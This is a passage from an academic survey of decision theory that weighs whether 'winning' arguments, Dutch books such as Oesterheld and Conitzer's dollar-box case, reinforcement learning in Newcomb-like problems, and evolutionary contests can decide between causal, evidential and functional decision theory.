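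Weatherson offers a case without this instability. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A near-perfect predictor, which knows her plan but not the coin, then guesses how it landed. If it landed heads, every theory recommends "Up", which pays 40 if the guess is right and 400 if it is wrong. On tails, EDT recommends "Down", which gives away the result but pays 44. An EDT player therefore averages (40 + 44) / 2 = 42. A causal theory that Gallow defends recommends "Up" on tails too, so the predictor learns nothing and guesses at random. The four equally likely payoffs are then 40, 400, 40 and 28, which average 127.

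Weatherson then points out that EDT's followers would be richer if the 400 were lowered to below 60. Yet the two theories disagree only about what to do on tails, and the 400 is payable only on heads. Which theory's followers end up richer therefore depends on a number that neither theory uses where they disagree. He concludes that evidentialists cannot coherently use the taunt, though people who judge whole plans still might.

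### Fair problems

Defenders of a success standard usually limit it to fair problems. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which known supporters of CDT choose from a five-star menu and supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT supporters eat better, but this is no evidence for their theory. Greene excludes such cases by requiring that rewards make no essential reference to the theory an agent uses. Newcomb's problem meets this requirement because the predictor rewards an expected act, regardless of how the agent arrives at it. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly consider cases in which the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on what she does or would do.

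Even with this restriction, there may be no theory whose followers always do best. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, describes how to build a troublesome problem for any theory X. The agent may take only one of two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $2,000 if X forbids taking it, and nothing if X permits taking it. The agent knows this rule.

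| X permits | Opaque box | X's follower gets | A rival's follower can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 for certain |

In the first two rows, an agent following a rival theory that reverses X's advice earns $1,000 more. In the third, an agent following a rival that always recommends the transparent box earns at least as much and sometimes more. If we build X's answer to this problem into an improved theory, the recipe produces a new problem for that theory.

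The case is hard to dismiss as unfair. Every player finds the same boxes and gets the same amount for the same act, so the causalist's complaint about unequal opportunities does not apply. Whoever sets up the boxes must work out what X recommends, which may require specifying a player's prior beliefs, but doesn't need to know which theory the player follows. A rule excluding problems whose descriptions mention a decision theory could be avoided by stating the amounts in the boxes instead, though the player would then no longer need to reason about X and the puzzle would disappear. It is not obvious which feature a fairness rule should be based on.

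Skalse considers another defence, that followers of X and of its rival do not face the same problem. He distinguishes three senses in which two situations can be the same: they physically involve the same acts and consequences, they look the same to the agents, or the agents assign the same probabilities to everything. Agents who know which theory they follow are not in the same situation in the third sense, so requiring sameness in that sense would rule out the counterexample. But it would also rule out the comparison in Newcomb's problem, where followers of CDT and EDT who know their own theory have different beliefs about the opaque box.

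One might also say that X is right to recommend the transparent box because its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. This defence imagines a change in the theory's output, which is how FDT evaluates choices. Skalse notes the odd consequence that, if the rival's follower is right to take the opaque box, the rational act depends on which theory one already holds.

### What makes two choices the same

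Schwarz thinks that every argument that the richer agent chose better depends on a disputed way of grouping people. Ahmed groups them by the information they have when they choose, and Schwarz by the facts outside their control. Defenders of FDT put people who see a full box in the same group as people who see an empty one. Each grouping favours the theory of those who use it, just as each metric for the termite letter fitted one kind of theory. Schwarz says that no side, including his own, has a neutral argument for its grouping.

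Gallow's dialogue shows how hard it is to repair a metric without changing the theory. The two-boxer first proposes that a choice is irrational if the alternative would have earned more in the series of rounds she expects to face. This standard gives the causal verdict in Newcomb's problem but fails in a game with two doors, where $100 is behind whichever door the predictor expects her not to open. If the predictor is 80% reliable, she averages $20 whichever door she opens, and would have averaged $80 by opening the other. Both choices are therefore irrational by this standard, even though she must open one of the doors.

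After two more attempts, she decides to compare how much each choice wastes, meaning the average amount by which the alternative would have done better, given the boxes or doors that the chooser can expect to face. Either door now wastes $60, so both are permissible, and two-boxing is still right in Newcomb's problem. But the new metric is also a new version of CDT, and it has its own drawback. In another game, envelope Y holds $20, and envelope X holds $100 if a 90% reliable predictor expects the player to take Y. Taking X earns $10 on average and wastes $10. Taking Y earns $20 and wastes $70, because X would have averaged $90. X is therefore the better choice by this metric, even though people who take it end up with half as much money on average. The two-boxer accepts this because she thinks a rational choice creates wealth and need not leave the chooser rich, while the one-boxer finds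 it silly.

### Does FDT win?

A success standard seems to favor FDT most, since its followers do well in both versions of Newcomb's problem. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz questions whether they do better overall. In his example, someone threatens to reveal a ruinous secret unless you pay $1, and you will never be in such a situation again. FDT says to refuse, because people who would refuse are less likely to be threatened. Schwarz finds this insane, since the threat has already arrived. Among people who are threatened, CDT's followers pay and do far better than FDT's. FDT's followers do better only if we also count the threats they never receive. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent could reasonably count these, but even then, which theory does better depends on the agent's surroundings.

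He also describes a case in which FDT seems to make its followers' lives worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values his existence highly. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them. A follower of CDT in his position stays childless and is happier. A defender might exclude the case as unfair because the man's existence depended on his father's choice rather than his own. But each prisoner's sentence in the clone example also depends on what someone else does, so the defender would have to explain why only the father's choice makes a case unfair.

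Schwarz adds that we could get some of FDT's advantages by changing what agents want. A proud follower of CDT who would rather be ruined than submit will refuse to pay, and prisoners who care about each other's sentences will stay silent. This wouldn't help in Newcomb's problem, which he thinks practically never arises in a world like ours.

A recent online essay by a defender of updateless reasoning tries to define a fair test more exactly. It treats a decision problem as a program that can query an agent's decision procedure for its choices in various situations but can't inspect how the procedure works. The score is the average payoff over the whole problem, and the test is fair to a procedure only if the beliefs supplied to it match what actually happens. The transparent-box problem meets this condition, and one-boxing scores higher in it. The smoking-gene case may not meet it for CDT,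 because if everyone in the case follows CDT and smokes, the supposed correlation between smoking and the gene can't appear.

This is more precise, but it assumes that we should score a procedure across all the situations in which the program uses it. Someone looking at an empty box can still ask why the other situations matter to her. The requirement of accurate beliefs is also disputable. A looser version lets the predictor consider what an agent would do on seeing a full box, even if no full box ever appears. A stricter version requires an agent in such an imagined situation to consider that the situation may be imaginary, which can give her a reason to take one box without any updateless theory.

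An updateless agent also needs a starting point from which to judge her plans, and the problem doesn't supply one. Greene finds a similar gap in a theory of Meacham's, under which people follow the plan that looked best before they had any evidence. Read causally, the theory recommends planning to one-box only if the prediction might not have been made yet. If the predictor makes its forecast at noon on July 1, 2017, the agent must therefore estimate, without any evidence, the probability that this moment is still to come. With the usual payoffs and a nearly perfect predictor, she should plan to take both boxes if that probability is below about one in a thousand. Greene doubts that such a probability can be specified.

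## Whether exploitation, learning or competition gives a neutral test

Two-boxers can explain their small winnings in Newcomb's problem by saying that nobody offered them the million. Someone who could have kept his money but took a bet that loses on average does not have that excuse. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) construct a case in which CDT recommends such a bet. They also give a practical reason to take it more seriously than Newcomb's problem. Hardly anyone expects to meet Newcomb's predictor, but if followers of CDT will voluntarily hand over money, other people have an incentive to set up the situation in which they do.

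### Two boxes at a dollar each

A seller offers two boxes that cost $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both think her prediction is 75% likely to be right, and he has no way of choosing at random that she cannot foresee.

Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3. On average, the box is therefore worth $0.75 and he loses $0.25. Under EDT, he should keep his dollar.

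CDT tells him to buy. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. Box 1 is full unless she predicted he would buy it, and the same goes for box 2:

Probability that box 1 is full: p₀ + p₂

Probability that box 2 is full: p₀ + p₁

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two sums add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1. So at least one box is full with probability 1/2 or more. Under CDT, that box is worth at least $1.50, which is at least $0.50 more than its price.

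The buyer knows that the box he picks will probably be empty, but under the orthodox version of CDT he can't use this knowledge, because his purchase has no effect on what is inside. He must use the probability he had before taking his own choice into account. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is worth 75 cents, and he regrets buying it.

The seller needs little skill at prediction. Suppose she predicts correctly 55% of the time and puts in $2.10 instead of $3. CDT then values at least one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but a box the buyer chooses returns 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.95, on average.

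### Paying to avoid the offer

A causal decision theorist might answer that the two sides disagree about what "losing on average" means, since they calculate averages differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore extend the case into a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer she will cancel the offer if he pays her $0.20. He can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

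| What the buyer does | Result |
|---|---|
| Pays on Monday | Loses $0.20 for certain |
| Refuses on Monday, buys a box on Tuesday | Loses $0.25 on average |
| Refuses on Monday, buys nothing on Tuesday | Loses nothing |

The last row is the best, but a follower of CDT knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday. Under CDT, he treats his future choice like any other event he can predict, so he expects to lose $0.25 and pays $0.20 to prevent it. The fault seems to lie in Tuesday's choice, because someone who followed EDT on Monday and knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday would pay the $0.20 too.

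### How causal decision theorists can respond

One response is that a sensible buyer would make himself unpredictable. If he chose with a coin that the seller couldn't foresee, he would find $3 half the time and make $0.50 on average. But people are bad at being unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that, as of October 2020, had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A computer program whose code the seller can read may be unable to surprise her. Also, under orthodox CDT, the buyer never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying the better-looking box, and a seller who could see him toss one could empty both boxes in response.

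In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz rejects the orthodox version instead. He thinks an act must still look best once the buyer has taken into account what choosing it tells him about the boxes. Buying either box fails this test because the other box then looks better. Buying nothing also fails because both boxes then look full. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than a follower of EDT. If she can foresee it, no option is stable. Schwarz suggests that rationality may then give no guidance, though he sees no appeal in the idea that buying is right.

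Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves discuss a different repair, which gives the buyer several sets of probabilities instead of one. Under one set box 1 is probably empty, and under another box 2 is. If he judges each option by the set that is worst for it, he declines both boxes. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both, because two-boxing is $1,000 better under every set. So a person can learn to decline the dollar boxes without becoming a one-boxer. Attitudes to risk may also matter, since the original case assumes a buyer who cares only about his average payoff. Solomon (2025) argues in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that in similar cases with a safe option, CDT recommends the gamble only to risk-neutral people.

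Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT". It does seem very damaging to orthodox CDT, but it is a much weaker argument for EDT, because some repairs to CDT keep two-boxing.

### Whether everyone must avoid a sure loss

Avoiding a sure loss seems like a standard that both causal and evidential decision theorists could accept. Dutch book arguments are among the most influential for maximising expected value, and Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be odd to rely on them for that purpose but ignore them when choosing between the two theories.

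Evidential decision theorists also have trouble with choices over time. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow imagines one choosing between boxes L and M for a poor orphan, Oliver. The contents depend on a prediction of her choice that is 90% reliable. If the prediction was L, then L holds $100 and M holds $110. If it was M, then L is empty and M holds $10. Under EDT, L is worth $90 and M is worth $20. Oliver has looked inside both boxes and wants to tell her what he saw, but she knows that if he does, she will take M, which always holds $10 more. She would therefore give up $60 of Oliver's money to keep him quiet, because taking L would still leave him an expected $30, which is more than the $20 she expects from M.

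She ends up ahead on average, so this isn't a Dutch book. But Oesterheld and Conitzer cite a paper in which Conitzer constructs one against evidential decision theorists, using Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about memory loss. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, under the assumptions about belief that make CDT and EDT inconsistent, every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates is inconsistent too.

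Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that some reversals are easier to excuse than others. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT changes her mind when the predictor finishes examining her, because she loses her influence over the opaque box. With transparent boxes, a follower of EDT changes her mind when she sees the contents. But in the dollar-box case, the buyer learns nothing and loses no influence between Monday and Tuesday. His assessment changes only because he now faces Tuesday's choice.

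This is a good reason to find CDT's reversal worse, but it doesn't persuade those who think a series of choices can end badly without any of them being irrational. Gallow calls such cases an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons", comparing an exploitable person to a society that overuses a shared resource, where each member acts rationally and everyone suffers. In his example, three boxes A, B and C form a cycle. The player picks one and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next. The box in which the predictor expects her to end up is empty, the one after it holds $100, and the one before it holds a bill for $100. Suppose she holds A. If the predictor expected her to keep it, A is empty and B holds $100. If the predictor expected her to swap, A holds the bill and B is empty. B is worth $100 more than A either way, so CDT recommends swapping. If the predictor is infallible, she ends up with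 an empty box and $60 less, whereas a follower of EDT keeps her first box and loses nothing.

Schwarz agrees that the loss doesn't show her to be irrational, but he rejects the comparison. Tragedies of the commons happen because people want different things, while the player's earlier and later selves both want her to finish with as much money as possible. He thinks the case is more like Newcomb's problem. The predictor leaves the follower of EDT with an empty box and the follower of CDT with a bill, so the game favours EDT from the start.

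The philosopher Brian Hedden takes the separation of selves further. As Clifton and DiGiovanni explain his view, the person choosing on Tuesday is a different decision-maker from the one who chose on Monday, and has no duty to spare Monday's chooser a loss. Monday's chooser should bind Tuesday's if she can. Otherwise, she should treat Tuesday's choice as a fact about her surroundings, which makes it sensible to pay $0.20 to avoid a worse expected loss. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had defended standard decision theory similarly, arguing that a rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only when people can't bind themselves. Meacham rejects this principle.

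Everyone can agree that losing nothing is better than losing $0.20, but not everyone accepts that we should assess Monday's and Tuesday's choices together, as one plan. Those who do have a strong case against orthodox CDT, though they have already taken a step towards judging policies instead of acts.

### Learning from what has paid

An agent can repeat whatever has gone well, even though we never observe what the other choice would have yielded and experience may therefore seem unable to show which theory is right. Psychologists call this tendency to repeat successful actions the law of effect, and Oesterheld used it in the 2018 note to derive EDT from past success.

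Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem many times, sometimes taking one box and sometimes both, and records her winnings each time. Over many rounds, her average winnings after each choice approach her expected winnings given that choice, which is the value EDT assigns to it. If she then makes the choice with the higher average, she will therefore take one box.

The assumption enters when she credits each act in her record with everything that followed it, including money that was already in the box. A causal decision theorist could instead open both boxes after every round and record how much less each choice earned than the other would have, as in the 200-player tournament. Both records would be accurate, but an agent who learned from the second would take both boxes.

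The result also depends on which past cases we count. If we pool many people's records in the smoking-gene problem, smokers have more cancer, so abstaining looks better. If one person could live the same life many times, her gene would be the same each time, and her record would show that smoking did no harm.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, including Oesterheld and Skalse, show in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that whether a learning program comes to take one box depends on the predictor and on the learner. This contradicts the claim, sometimes made, that any learning program would come to one-box because one-boxing brings in more money. They study programs that estimate how much reward each action brings and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows how likely the program is to take one box,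 but not what it will do in a particular round. It fills the opaque box with that probability. The opaque box is worth 10 when full, and the transparent box is worth 5.

| How often the program one-boxes | Average when it one-boxes | Average when it two-boxes | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 10 | 15 (if it tried) | 10 |
| Half the time | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Never | 0 (if it tried) | 5 | 5 |

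At every mixture, two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing, so the program's estimates push it towards two-boxing. As it shifts, the predictor fills the box less often and the average payoffs of both actions fall. If the program settles at all while still trying both actions, it must settle on two-boxing, with an average of 5. It would have earned 10 by always taking one box. With the usual predictor, which forecasts the actual choice with a fixed accuracy, the same program would learn to one-box.

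Bell and colleagues prove more generally that such a program can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, meaning one under which every action it takes is at least as good as the alternatives, given that it follows that policy. The proof assumes that the program's estimates become accurate and that it eventually almost always chooses the action with the highest estimate. A program that stops exploring can still settle on one-boxing if it does so early and never tries two-boxing again, because it then has no estimate that would lead it to switch.

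Other programs never settle. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a man must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death can predict the man's policy and goes to the city where he expects to find him. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A common type of program chooses whichever city it currently favours, except for occasional random experiments, so it can't hold to an even split and keeps changing its favourite. In a version where being caught in Aleppo is less bad, Bell and colleagues found that a program whose randomness declined slowly enough reliably learned the best policy, which is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time.

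One could score whole policies instead of single actions, for example by one-boxing for a month and then two-boxing for a month. A program that did this in the game above would compare 10 with 5 and take one box. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes the results of Bell and colleagues as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. It presents a program that handles small Newcomb-like problems by planning for the lowest expected reward among the possibilities it considers. The paper compares this program with ordinary learners on worst-case robustness, so someone still has to decide to use the worst case as the standard.

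The reward can also depend on a decision theory. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to get the highest score from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected value of the agent's action. This involves two decision theories, the agent's own and the one the overseer uses to calculate the score. If the overseer couldn't see into the opaque box and scored each choice by CDT's formula, two-boxing would always earn the higher score, no matter how often one-boxers became millionaires.

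### Letting the theories compete

Evolution may seem more impartial than a philosopher or an overseer, since success depends only on leaving more descendants. Topper (2020) had FDT compete directly with CDT in a simulated evolutionary environment, and also examined FDT on classical problems from game theory. He reports that FDT performs well and argues that its potential for superiority is robust. EDT did not take part, so we can't tell from the contest whether FDT has any advantage over it.

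A hypothetical contest shows how much depends on the rules. Half of a population follows FDT and half follows CDT. They meet in random pairs, and each cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. CDT followers always defect.

| | FDT's average | CDT's average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can tell who follows which theory | 2 | 1 |
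| Nobody can tell | 1.5 | 3 |

If people can recognise each other's theories, followers of FDT cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else. They average 2 and soon outnumber their rivals. If people can't recognise each other's theories, a follower of FDT reasons that she will earn 3 half the time and nothing otherwise if she cooperates, which averages 1.5, but only 1 if FDT recommends defecting. She therefore cooperates, and followers of CDT earn twice as much at her expense.

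In the second case the group following FDT shrinks, although FDT gave them the best available advice by its own standard. A supporter could fairly say that she wanted a high score and never cared about beating her neighbours. Adding EDT might not help to separate the theories, because an evidentialist who regards her choice as evidence of what similar people will do has the same reason to cooperate with them as a follower of FDT.

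Which decision theory would spread by evolution depends on the games, the payoffs, how well players recognise each other and how many of each kind there are at the start. Once these are fixed, the result is definite. A causal decision theorist can accept that result and still ask why she should choose today as the ancestors of a large population would have chosen.

### Winning in general

Clifton and DiGiovanni argue more broadly in "Winning isn't enough" that "good performance" gives little guidance about rules for forming beliefs or rules for choosing.

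They start with dominated strategies, by which they mean strategies that a person is certain will turn out worse than some alternative. Everyone should avoid these, but the standard arguments show only that a person who does so behaves as if she were maximising expected value for some set of probabilities and goals. They don't establish which probabilities she should have, or even that she must calculate with probabilities. She could use a range of probabilities, rule out the plans that fare worse than an alternative under every one of them, and choose among the rest on other grounds.

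Past success has a different weakness, which is that it's a useful guide only if whatever produced it is still at work in the new case. Going with one's gut, for example, may work well for judging people but badly for picking stocks. To judge whether a good record will carry over, we need beliefs about how the world works, and we can't justify all of those beliefs by their own past success without circular reasoning. Guarantees of good long-run performance don't solve this problem, because they depend on being able to keep trying after a failure. Clifton and DiGiovanni are concerned with decisions about advanced AI, where some mistakes may be permanent. They conclude that we also need principles we accept for reasons other than performance, such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses.

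Some readers thought the essay was attacking a position nobody holds. One commenter knew of no one who believed that avoiding dominated strategies is enough to decide what to do, and asked for quotations. The authors replied that arguments from sure loss are familiar in the field, but agreed that citations would have helped. The complaint is partly fair, but people do say that one-boxing is better because one-boxers win, and the essay's argument applies to them.

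Another commenter defended winning as a guide, arguing that thinking about it reminds us to ask which situations will actually arise. In the transparent-box problem, for example, the people who find the million are those disposed to make the dominated choice. This advice is useful for choosing a policy, but not for judging a single act.

In a third exchange, again about choices over time, a commenter asked whether someone who used a range of probabilities and made a new plan at every step could still end up with a sure loss. The authors agreed that she could, unless she also ruled out plans that looked dominated from her earlier point of view. They added that this matters only to people who think rationality makes demands across time, which Hedden denies.

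### Questions with agreed answers

Some parts of decision theory can be tested in the ordinary way. In 2024 Oesterheld and four co-authors published "A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems", written for language models. It separates capability questions, which have an uncontroversially correct answer, from attitude questions, which have no answer key because decision theorists disagree on them. What EDT recommends to the buyer of the dollar boxes would be a capability question, and whether he should follow EDT would be an attitude question.

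Among the models of that time, those that did better on the capability questions tended to give answers more favourable to EDT on the attitude questions. This correlation doesn't necessarily support EDT, because a model's attitudes may come from the texts and feedback that its developers used in training. Being good at working out what each theory recommends also doesn't obviously make a model good at judging which theory to follow, since professional decision theorists are good at the former and still disagree about the latter.
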